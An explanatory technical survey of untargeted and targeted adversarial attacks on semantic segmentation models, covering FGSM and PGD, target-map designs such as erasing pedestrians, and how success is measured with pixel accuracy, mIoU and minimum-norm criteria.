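# Untargeted and targeted adversarial attacks on image segmentation models

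## How segmentation models label pixels and how small image changes mislead them

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Its uses include automated driving and medical imaging. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the image, usually too faintly for a person to notice, to make the model assign wrong classes. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong classes, while a targeted attack aims for classes the attacker has chosen. Researchers mostly run such attacks on models they have access to, because the errors that a small change can cause are a measure of how robust a model is.

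Most knowledge of these attacks comes from image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole picture. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out that segmentation has been studied less. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes existing segmentation models as significantly vulnerable.

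### From image to label map

A segmentation model classifies every pixel in an image. It outputs one score per class at each pixel, and the highest score decides the label. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016) introduced an influential design, the fully convolutional network (FCN), built from existing image classifiers. Those classifiers passed small filters over the image, layer after layer, and ended in layers that discarded all information about position. The FCN rewrites these last layers as filters too, so it produces a coarse grid of class scores instead of a single list, and then interpolates the grid up to the size of the image. Later designs change the intermediate layers a great deal, but their output has the same form.

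In symbols, an image $x$ with $N$ pixels and three colour channels is a list of $3N$ numbers between 0 and 1. The model turns it into $K$ scores at each pixel $i$, one for each class $k$. These raw scores $z_{k,i}$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one:

$$p_{k,i} = \frac{e^{z_{k,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_{j,i}}}, \qquad \hat{y}_i = \arg\max_k z_{k,i}.$$

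The labels $\hat{y}_i$ of all the pixels make up the label map. Suppose a model has only three classes, road, pavement and car, and their logits at some pixel are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the pixel gets the label "road".

Both training and attacking need a number that tells how wrong the model is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a stated class. With the true class $y_i$ as the stated class, the loss at one pixel and the loss for the whole image are

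$$\ell_i = -\log p_{y_i,i} = -z_{y_i,i} + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_{j,i}}, \qquad L(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i.$$

The example pixel's loss is 0.17 if its true label is road and 3.17 if it is car. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower $L$ on fixed images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, typically to raise $L$.

The true labels come from people, who don't always label the same image the same way. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that when the dataset's annotator relabelled 61 images after six months, only 82.4% of the pixels got the same class. A model can therefore be counted as wrong on many pixels even without an attack.

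Three datasets recur in the experiments. ADE20K holds about 25,000 everyday scenes, and its benchmark has 150 classes, including shapeless "stuff" such as sky and wall. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012) describes the 2012 edition of Pascal VOC, which has twenty object classes, such as aeroplane and sofa, and a background class for everything else. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents street scenes from 50 cities, 5,000 of them finely labelled, with 19 scored classes and no background class. On Pascal VOC, an attacker who wants a plausible false output can target "background" for every pixel, as if the image contained none of the twenty objects. On Cityscapes, the attacker has to assign every pixel to a definite part of a street scene. Both datasets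 also mark some pixels as void, for instance along object borders, and scoring skips these.

### How large a change the attacker may make

Without a limit on the change, an attack would prove nothing, since anyone can fool a model by painting over the picture. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ sets the limit. Writing $\delta$ for what the attacker adds to the image, the standard condition is

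$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $j$ runs over all $3N$ colour values. This is the maximum norm: only the largest single change counts, and the attacker may change every value in the image by that much at once.

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 1/255 therefore lets an attack change each red, green and blue value by up to one level, while a budget of 8/255 lets it move a value of 120 to anywhere between 112 and 128. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tried budgets from 0.25 to 32 levels. Every network they tested made errors even at 0.25. They reported that the change became visible to the naked eye at about 4 levels and was conspicuous at 32.

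Budgets below one level are odd because a change of, say, a quarter of a level would disappear when the image is saved as a normal file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that an 8-bit image discards all information finer than 1/255 of its range, so a sensible classifier should have no reason to react to it. Results at such budgets are a fair measure of the model as a mathematical function of real numbers, but they do not describe a picture that somebody could send.

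### Who can read the gradients

The strongest common attacks need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, which measures how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute this gradient by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can submit images and look at the outputs, or build the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available and hope that it also works on the hidden model.

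Attackers with less access to a model usually do less damage. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of small photographs that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box attacks carried over from other models. Someone who wants to know how badly a model can fail will therefore start with white-box attacks.

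For cross-entropy the gradient has a simple form. At a single pixel, leaving out the index $i$,

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \,\nabla_x z_k.$$

Following the loss gradient pushes the true class's logit down and each other logit up in proportion to its class's probability. In the road example, the weights are −0.16 for road, +0.11 for pavement and +0.04 for car, so most of the upward push goes to pavement, the second most probable class.

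### One step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues used an argument about linear models to turn the gradient into an attack. Suppose a score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs. Under a maximum-norm budget, each input can change by at most $\varepsilon$, and the score rises most when every input moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights, so the effect of a fixed budget grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

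An example with invented weights shows how much this matters for an image. In the main network of Shelhamer and colleagues, each output depends on a square of 404 by 404 pixels, its receptive field, which contains 489,648 colour values. If a score were a weighted sum of these values and every weight had size 0.001, changing each value by one level in the direction that raises the score would raise it by 1.9, nearly enough to close the gap between road and pavement in the example above. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by 0.003.

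Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM for short, takes a single step. For a classifier with one label $y$ and loss $\ell$ it is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\big).$$

For segmentation the per-pixel losses go into one sum before the sign:

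$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x \ell_i(x,y_i)\Big).$$

Dividing by $N$ would make no difference because it doesn't change the signs. The order of the operations matters because each colour value can move in only one direction. If raising a value would increase the loss at some pixels and lower it at others, the step follows whichever total is larger, so some pixels may be more securely labelled afterwards than before.

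Even a crude single-step attack such as FGSM can be enough to mislead a segmentation model. Arnab and colleagues used it on PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, and let it change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, a noticeable amount. PSPNet kept 2.5% of its clean overlap score on Cityscapes and 27.9% on Pascal VOC. The team suspected that something about the Cityscapes data makes networks more vulnerable to single-step attacks, but did not establish what.

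Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every colour value back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original, and into the valid range from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that moves the same way four times reaches the edge of the budget and stays there until the gradient changes sign. The version for segmentation differs only in the loss, with the average $L$ over all pixels in place of $\ell$:

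$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x \ell_i(x^{(t)},y_i)\Big)\Big).$$

(The name says "descent" although the attack here climbs; climbing the loss is descending its negative.)

PGD owes its reputation to an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They restarted it up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence came from small classifiers, and even for classifiers the conjecture depends on choosing the step size and loss well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that plain PGD can badly overstate robustness. One model they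 tested was so confident that the cross-entropy gradient was computed as zero at almost every input value. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no predicted label, was enough to make the attack work again. Their variant, APGD, chooses the step size automatically. It starts with large steps and, whenever progress stalls, halves them and returns to the best point so far.

*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attacked segmentation models using APGD steps with several losses. With plain cross-entropy as the loss, an ordinarily trained PSPNet went from labelling 95.3% of Cityscapes pixels correctly on clean images to 22.1% under a budget of 0.25/255 and 3.9% under 1/255. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, helps models withstand much larger budgets. A Pascal VOC model trained that way labelled 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean images, 89.0%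 at 4/255, 77.2% at 8/255 and 53.1% at 12/255.

### Why segmentation is harder to attack than classification

An attack on an image classifier has to change only one label, while an attack on a segmentation model has to change the label of every pixel with a single perturbation. A full Cityscapes image measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, so the attack must satisfy 2,097,152 conditions, minus the void pixels. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) point out in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that many classifier attacks cannot handle so many conditions because they tune one penalty weight for one condition. Their own attack aims to change 99% of the scored pixels, which can leave about 20,000 pixels in a Cityscapes image with their true labels.

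The computation also takes a lot of memory and time. Computing one gradient for a large network on a full Cityscapes image took about 22 GiB of memory, and running 500 iterations on each of the 500 validation images took about a day with the largest model tested.

The attacker also cannot deal with the pixels one at a time, because they share context. When Shelhamer and colleagues hid the background from a trained network, its overlap score on the objects fell only from 84.8 to 81.0, so the network relied mainly on the objects' own pixels. But a network trained and tested with the objects hidden still scored 37.8, using the surroundings and the outline of the gap. Later networks gather context more deliberately, which attackers can exploit. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019), changing a few patches in a static part of a scene altered the labels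 of moving objects elsewhere. The effect was far greater in PSPNet and two other context-gathering networks than in a simple FCN. Because of shared context, a change in one place can flip many distant labels, but it can also undo a flip that the attack has already achieved. Song and colleagues argue that existing attacks neglect these relations between pixels. Their attack begins with the pixels where the model is least confident and spreads to the more confident ones.

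All this makes segmentation models hard to attack by optimisation, and early work mistook that difficulty for safety. Arnab and colleagues ran their iterative attack for only ten steps at a budget of 8 levels, whereas Matyasko and colleagues allow 300 steps. At a budget of 1/255, the networks in Arnab's study kept overlap scores of around 50%. Rony and colleagues, using an attack designed to handle many conditions, reduced a different network's score to 2.1% with little more than half that budget. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but architecture alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

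## What each attack asks of the label map

Comparing attacks requires a fixed definition of success, and segmentation has more than one. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* states that robustness for this task "is not clearly defined". Most attacks lower a score as far as a fixed budget allows, while the attack of Rony and colleagues searches for the smallest budget that does a set amount of damage. Writing both aims as conditions on single pixels removes much of the confusion.

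### The conditions at each pixel

For a classifier with one label per image, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) treats untargeted and targeted attacks as the same problem of finding the nearest image whose predicted label is in a set of accepted labels. The set contains every label except the true one for an untargeted attack, and only the label the attacker chose for a targeted attack.

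In segmentation the same condition applies at every pixel at once. Let $S$ be the set of scored pixels, which leaves out the void ones, and let $\hat{y}_i(x+\delta)$ be the label that the model gives pixel $i$ after the attack. The untargeted conditions are

$$\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) \neq y_i \quad \text{for every } i \in S,$$

and the targeted conditions, for a target map $t$, are

$$\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) = t_i \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

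Both attacks must keep $x+\delta$ a valid image. With $K$ classes, $(K-1)^{|S|}$ label maps meet the untargeted conditions and exactly one meets the targeted conditions. For example, a two-pixel image with three classes has nine possible label maps, of which four are wrong at both pixels and one matches the target.

In practice, researchers rarely require an attack to succeed on every pixel. Matyasko and colleagues describe an attack as a perturbation that lowers pixel accuracy or another standard score, and Rony and colleagues require only 99% of the conditions to be met. The strict requirement is still the place to start because it allows proofs.

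The conditions also need a reference map, which is not always the true labels. *SegPAR* (2026) presents an attack that sees only the model's output labels and may alter only a small number of pixels. It counts a label as changed when it differs from the model's own label on the clean image, and uses the true labels only in the final evaluation. The two references differ wherever the model was wrong on the clean image. If the model labels a strip of pavement as road, for example, those pixels already count as successes against the true labels. Against the clean prediction they still have to change, and a change to "pavement" counts as a success even though it corrects a mistake. One of the Cityscapes models that Rony and colleagues attacked labels 96.4% of pixels correctly on clean images, so the choice of reference affects 3.6% of its pixels, more than the 1% that can fail the condition under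 their success threshold.

### When a targeted success is also an untargeted one

Write $\varepsilon_U$ for the size of the smallest perturbation that meets the untargeted conditions, and $\varepsilon_T(t)$ for the size of the smallest one that makes the model output the map $t$. If no perturbation does so, the size is infinite. Suppose that the target map differs from the truth at every scored pixel. Any $\delta$ that meets the targeted conditions then gives

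$$\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) = t_i \neq y_i \quad \text{for every } i \in S,$$

so it meets the untargeted conditions as well. The perturbations that reach the target are a subset of those that make every pixel wrong, and the minimum over a set is never larger than the minimum over one of its subsets. Therefore

$$\varepsilon_U \le \varepsilon_T(t).$$

One can go a step further. Every untargeted success produces some map that is wrong at every pixel, and an attacker could have named that map as the target beforehand. So

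$$\varepsilon_U = \min_{t \,:\, t_i \neq y_i \text{ for all } i \in S} \varepsilon_T(t).$$

An untargeted attack is a targeted attack in which the attacker may choose the target last, after finding which wrong map is easiest to produce. Every successful targeted attack therefore also succeeds as an untargeted one, but a perturbation can ruin a label map without producing the map the attacker intended.

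The inequality applies to the smallest perturbations that exist, which an algorithm may fail to find. A search that works poorly under the untargeted conditions can still return a smaller perturbation for the targeted attack than for the untargeted one.

The argument holds only if $t_i \neq y_i$ at every pixel. If $t_i = y_i$ at even one pixel, the targeted attack must keep a label that the untargeted attack must change. No perturbation can then meet both sets of conditions, and either attack may require the smaller perturbation.

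A targeted attack can need a smaller perturbation than an untargeted one. In a made-up image with two grey pixels, pixel 1 changes its label once its own grey value rises by 0.5 levels, and pixel 2 changes once its own value rises by 3. The untargeted attack must change both labels, so it needs a perturbation of 3 levels under the maximum norm. If the target map gives pixel 1 its new label and keeps pixel 2's label the same, the targeted attack needs only 0.5 levels, a sixth as much.

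Keeping a pixel's label unchanged can also be the hard part. Suppose both labels now depend on one shared value, so that a rise of 0.3 permanently changes pixel 2's label and a rise of 0.5 changes pixel 1's. The untargeted aim requires a rise of 0.5. No rise, however large, can change only pixel 1's label, because pixel 2's always changes first. Real models lie between these two extremes because their pixels share context but do not all depend on the same values in the same way.

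The size of the perturbation an attack needs also depends on how many pixels it must make wrong. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* computes a guaranteed lower bound on this size, measured in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares of all changes). It gives each pixel a minimum perturbation size, which is zero if the model already gets that pixel wrong. It then adds the squares of these sizes, starting with the smallest, until it has counted enough pixels, and takes the square root. If two pixels have minimum sizes of 0.5 and 3, making one wrong takes a perturbation of at least 0.5, and making both wrong takes at least $\sqrt{0.5^2+3^2}$, or about 3.04.

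A successful targeted attack need not be a successful untargeted attack, even if each has to succeed on only 99% of the pixels. Suppose the target map matches the true labels on a share $a$ of the scored pixels. After a successful targeted attack, a pixel can be wrong only if its target label is wrong, which is true of a share $1-a$, or if the attack missed its target there, which is true of at most 0.01. The share of wrong pixels is therefore at most $1.01-a$, so it can reach the 0.99 needed for untargeted success only if $a$ is 0.02 or less. For example, if 70% of the scored pixels in a Pascal VOC image are background and the attacker targets "background" everywhere, a successful attack leaves at most 31% of the pixels wrong.

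A simple fix is to hold both attacks to the same pixels. Let $C$ be the set of pixels where $t_i \neq y_i$. The untargeted attack then has to produce wrong labels on $C$, and can produce any labels elsewhere. Every successful targeted attack again meets the untargeted conditions, and in the first two-pixel example both attacks need a perturbation of size 0.5. Without this restriction, a comparison of the two aims also reflects a difference in how many pixels have to change.

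### Kinds of target map

Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, sort attacks on driving systems by what the attacker wants the output to look like. They distinguish four options:

- *Untargeted*: as many wrong labels as possible, with no preference among them.
- *Static target*: one fixed map whatever the input, for example an empty street.
- *Dynamic target*: the model's usual output, except that certain classes disappear, for example all pedestrians.
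- *Confusing target*: the usual output, except that certain objects change position or size. A pedestrian who shrinks in the label map may seem further away.

They keep this choice separate from how many images a perturbation must work on, so a targeted perturbation may be made for one image or many.

The scheme fits attackers with a practical purpose better than it fits experiments. Two of the target maps in the table below, the least likely class and the random permutation, are not static because they vary with the image, and are neither dynamic nor confusing because they preserve nothing of the usual output. The last column shows where each map matches the true labels, which is where the inclusion argument fails.

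| Target map | Rule for $t_i$ | Where it agrees with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely class | the class with the lowest probability at pixel $i$ | only where the model ranks the true class last |
| Random permutation | $\pi(y_i)$, with $\pi(c) \neq c$ for every class $c$ | nowhere |
| One class everywhere | the same class $c$ at every pixel | wherever the true class is $c$ |
| Fixed foreign scene | the label at position $i$ in another scene | wherever the two scenes happen to match |
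| One class erased | the predicted label, with the erased region filled from its surroundings | wherever the model was right, outside the erased region |
| Majority label | the most common label at position $i$ in the training set | wherever the scene is typical |

Arnab and colleagues target the least likely class, a convention they took from image classification. If a model has only the classes road, pavement and car, and ranks them in that order at a road pixel, the target is "car", although "pavement" would be enough for an untargeted attack. Their iterative version looks up the least likely class again at every step, so the target can change along the way and there is no fixed map to compare the result with. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) observes that such targets make the output look unrealistic and "completely broken".

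Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, draw a new random permutation of the classes for each image. Every pixel of a dog may then have "train" as its target, so the target map keeps the objects' outlines and changes only their class labels. For simplicity, their experiments did not change the labels of background pixels.

The remaining maps in the table can pass for the output of a working model. Rony and colleagues choose such targets because an untargeted attack can produce label maps so unnatural that a system could easily filter them out. On Pascal VOC, they target "background" everywhere. On Cityscapes, they take the majority label at each position and draw a smoother version of the resulting map. The smoother version has regions for road, pavement, cars, buildings, vegetation and sky, and some of it is unlabeled.

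The majority map gives each position the label that is correct there in the most training images. Before smoothing, it therefore matches the training labels on at least as many pixels as any other fixed map. This means it requires the fewest label changes on average, and that the inclusion argument fails at the most pixels. The perturbation may still not be smaller, because the attack must also preserve all the labels that already match.

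A fixed target taken from another scene requires more changes to the label map. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, used the label map of one Cityscapes scene as the target for every other image. They chose it as a hard test and describe it as having nothing in common with the input scenes. That is probably too strong at the pixel level, since most street scenes have road near the bottom and many have sky near the top. Their practical example is a fixed surveillance camera. An attacker could use the camera's label map from a quiet moment as the target for all later frames, so that burglars never appear in the output.

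When the camera moves, a frozen scene no longer fits, and the attacker may prefer to erase one class from whatever the model currently predicts. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, proposed such a map, and the same four researchers used it again in the paper on universal perturbations. For an erased class $o$, it is

$$t_i = \begin{cases} \hat{y}_i(x) & \text{if } \hat{y}_i(x) \neq o, \\ \hat{y}_{n(i)}(x) & \text{if } \hat{y}_i(x) = o, \end{cases}$$

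where $n(i)$ is the nearest pixel whose predicted class is not $o$. A pedestrian in front of a wall becomes wall, and the feet may become pavement. The map starts from the model's prediction because, as Metzen and colleagues point out, an attacker does not know the true labels. Rony and colleagues object that it is unclear which class an attack should erase in general. The objection has force for a benchmark, which has to treat all images alike, but much less for an attacker who wants to hide pedestrians.

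Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, give each erased pixel its second most likely label, having found that filling the gap from neighbouring pixels by clustering was too slow. Their method takes no search, but the second label can be similar to the erased class. For a pedestrian it might be "rider", which would hide very little. They also build maps that contain a fake object, by pasting in its outline from elsewhere, and maps that move an object, by erasing it in one place and pasting a fake in another. To enlarge a pedestrian, Assion and colleagues reverse the nearest-neighbour rule and give the pixels around the figure the pedestrian label.

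### Cases that test the definitions

Some medical models have only two classes, such as polyp and background, so a wrong label can only be the other label. Only one map then meets the untargeted conditions, the truth with its two classes swapped, and these conditions are the same as the targeted conditions for that map. An attacker would have little reason to want the swapped map, which labels the polyp as background and everything else as polyp. An attacker who wants a doctor to miss the polyp would target background everywhere, which differs from the truth only on the polyp. For polyp detection, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* likewise counts only the errors on pixels that truly belong to a polyp. Both attacks must turn those pixels into background. In the rest of the image, the targeted attack must keep the background label, while the untargeted attack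 must change it to polyp.

Attacks on one object raise a different difficulty. Suppose an attacker does not mind what a pedestrian turns into, but wants every other label to stay as it was. With $C$ as the set of pedestrian pixels, the conditions are

$$\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}_i(x) \ \text{ for } i \in C, \qquad \hat{y}_i(x+\delta) = \hat{y}_i(x) \ \text{ for } i \notin C.$$

This attack is untargeted on the pedestrian's pixels and targeted on all the others, which must keep their labels. If the pedestrian covers 20,000 pixels of a full Cityscapes image, that condition applies to nearly 2.08 million pixels. Extra conditions can't reduce the size of the smallest successful perturbation, and the example with the shared value shows that they can make success impossible. The attacks of Chen and colleagues also specify the labels that the object's pixels should take, so they are targeted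 on every pixel.

Dense Adversary Generation, the method of Xie and colleagues, is the hardest attack to classify. It pushes each pixel toward the wrong label that the permutation assigns, but drops the pixel from its calculation as soon as the model gives it any wrong label. If the permutation turns "dog" into "train" and the model labels a dog pixel "cat", the attack stops working on that pixel. Xie and colleagues write that the algorithm stops early once all pixels are "predicted as desired", but their formula only checks that no pixel still has its true label. By the conditions above, the method is an untargeted attack that uses a target map as a means, although *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, and *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* both call it targeted. Rony and colleagues also ran a version that keeps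 working on a pixel until it has the chosen label, which makes that version fully targeted. The least-likely-class attack of Arnab and colleagues is also hard to classify, because it pulls pixels toward a chosen class, but they evaluated it by the overlap with the true labels, where any wrong class counts as damage.

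## How success is counted for each kind of attack

Unlike Arnab and colleagues, Rony and colleagues judge each attack by its own goal, so a targeted attack succeeds only where the model gives the chosen label. The same perturbation can be a complete success by one measure and a weak attack by another.

### Pixel scores and overlap scores

Pixel accuracy is the share of scored pixels that have their true label. If a square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, the accuracy after an attack is

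$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big[\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) = y_i\big].$$

The pixel success rate counts the pixels that meet the attack's own condition. Its untargeted and targeted forms are

$$R_U = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big[\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) \neq y_i\big], \qquad R_T = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big[\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) = t_i\big].$$

The untargeted success rate is $1-\text{Acc}$. The targeted success rate can't be calculated from accuracy alone, because a misclassified pixel may be assigned to any of the other classes, not just the target.

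The usual score in segmentation is mIoU, the mean intersection over union. For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, $FN_c$ the number that it labels as something else, and $FP_c$ the number of other pixels that it wrongly labels $c$. Then

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\text{IoU}_c.$$

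*Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) explains that per-class accuracy ignores false positives, while mIoU accounts for them. A model that labels a whole image "road" finds every road pixel, but its IoU for road is low if most of the image is something else.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) use this relation to bound mIoU. Dropping $FP_c$ from the denominator can only raise the fraction, so mIoU is never larger than the average per-class accuracy. They used the bound to design an attack on mIoU that gives more weight to the pixels of rare classes. Against an adversarially trained Pascal VOC model at 8/255, the weighted attack reduced mIoU more than the same attack without the weights (to 38.4% rather than 40.6%), but reduced accuracy less (to 77.4% rather than 74.0%).

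Arnab and colleagues divide the mIoU under attack by the mIoU on clean images and call the result the IoU ratio:

$$\text{IoU ratio} = \frac{\text{mIoU on attacked images}}{\text{mIoU on clean images}}.$$

They wanted to compare networks whose clean scores differ, and they report that the ratio and the plain mIoU typically rank networks the same way. But the two rankings can differ. At 4/255, the mIoU of one ADE20K model that Croce and colleagues trained for 32 passes through the data fell from 26.0 to 14.2, which is 55% of its clean score. The same design trained for 128 passes fell from 28.7 to 14.9, or 52%. The first model has the higher ratio, although the second has the higher mIoU both with and without the attack.

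The ratio also depends on whether evaluators process clean and attacked images the same way. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found that two earlier evaluations had averaged the prediction for each clean image with the prediction for its mirrored copy, but had not done this for attacked images. This raises the clean score and makes the attack look more damaging.

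### The same image under two attacks

For example, an image might have 100 pixels, of which 80 are background, 10 belong to a cat and 10 to a sofa. The model labels them all correctly until an attack makes it label every pixel as background. If that was the target, the attack has succeeded on all 100 pixels, but as an untargeted attack it has succeeded on only the 20 cat and sofa pixels, because the other 80 are still labelled correctly. The IoU is 80/100 for background and zero for cat and sofa, so the mIoU is 0.8/3, or about 27%.

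Suppose a different attack makes the model label 60 of the background pixels as "cat" and changes nothing else. The IoU is 20/80 for background, 10/70 for cat and 10/10 for sofa, which gives an mIoU of about 46%.

| Score | Everything becomes background | 60 background pixels become "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted success, with background as the target | 100% | 20% |
| Untargeted success | 20% | 60% |
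| Pixel accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| mIoU | 27% | 46% |

The second attack makes three times as many pixels wrong as the first, but mIoU falls further under the first. The fall in mIoU therefore cannot be used to rank a targeted attack against an untargeted one. Once a targeted attack has fully succeeded, mIoU depends only on the target map and the true labels, not on how hard the target was to reach. In this example, mIoU is 27% with background as the target and would be zero with a permutation of the three classes.

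The two success rates are not directly comparable either. On this image, an attack that does nothing has a targeted success rate of 80%, because those pixels already match the target, and an untargeted success rate of zero. The same problem occurs on real data, where Halmosi and colleagues report that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set. Counting only the pixels where the target differs from the truth removes this problem. On those 20 pixels, the attack that turns everything into background has a success rate of 100% under either condition.

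### The 99% threshold

Attacks rarely have to succeed on every pixel to count as successful. Rony and colleagues require success on 99% of the scored pixels in each image. They argue that, from a security perspective, a model that is wrong on nearly every pixel has failed. They concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary and that an attack that met a lower one could also ruin the output, but they think reaching such a strict threshold with very small perturbations shows the attack's effectiveness more clearly.

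Rony and colleagues found that the published code for Xie and colleagues' earlier attack also stops at 99%, since the attack rarely reaches 100% on a dataset like Cityscapes, even after hundreds of iterations.

A threshold that is strict for an untargeted attack can be very lenient for a targeted one. For example, if the only object in a Pascal VOC image covers less than 1% of the scored pixels and the target is "background" everywhere, a correct segmentation meets the threshold before the attack begins.

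### Fixed budget or fixed success

Most evaluations set the budget and measure the damage. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

and the evaluator reports the accuracy or mIoU that remains. A minimum-norm attack reverses the roles. It fixes the success rate $R$, either $R_U$ or $R_T$, and looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches it:

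$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(x+\delta) \ge 0.99.$$

In both cases $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image.

An attack with a fixed budget gets partial credit, since making 60% of the pixels wrong counts for more than making 40% wrong. But this measure can't distinguish between models that all score zero. Halmosi and colleagues found that several models, some of them adversarially trained, scored near zero at 8/255. Minimum-norm attacks still showed a difference, with the ordinary models withstanding perturbations below 0.25/255 and some adversarially trained ones withstanding those below 0.5/255. The difference has little practical meaning because both limits are smaller than one colour level.

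When success means making 99% of the pixels wrong, an attack that makes 98% wrong has failed. Rony and colleagues record the perturbation of a failed attack as 255/255, the largest possible, so a few failures can dominate an average. One attack on a Cityscapes model had a median perturbation of 1.97 levels but an average of 96.57, because it failed on about 35% of the images. A curve can show the share of images on which the attack has not reached 99% at each perturbation budget, which is more informative than the median or the average. A lower curve means a stronger attack or a weaker model.

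An attack built for one way of counting success can do badly under the other. Halmosi and colleagues ran Rony and colleagues' attack on an adversarially trained Pascal VOC model and scaled any perturbation above 8/255 down to that size. The model still labelled 90.6% of the pixels correctly, compared with 92.8% on clean images. When they took the most damaging of ten attacks for each image, accuracy fell to 71.8%. A perturbation that must be much larger than 8/255 to reach 99% success may do little once scaled down.

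Croce and colleagues scored their fixed-budget attack by the 99% criterion, the measure used for the minimum-norm attack of Rony and colleagues. On 160 Pascal VOC images and an adversarially trained model, the fixed-budget attack succeeded on every image at 32/255, while the minimum-norm attack failed on 77% of them. The smallest perturbation an attack finds may therefore be large only because its search was poor.

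### Two numbers for hiding a class

An attack that hides pedestrians has to change a small part of the label map and preserve the rest. A single success rate over the whole map mostly measures how well the attack preserves the rest. For example, a pedestrian of 20,000 pixels covers 0.95% of a full Cityscapes image. If the target map changes only those pixels, an attack that does nothing matches it on 99.05% of the image and passes the 99% threshold, even though the model still labels the pedestrian.

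Fischer and colleagues therefore report two shares. If $C$ is the set of pixels that the model labels as the class $o$ on the clean image, and $B$ is the set of all other pixels, these are

$$H = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\big[\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) \neq o\big], \qquad P = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big[\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) = \hat{y}_i(x)\big].$$

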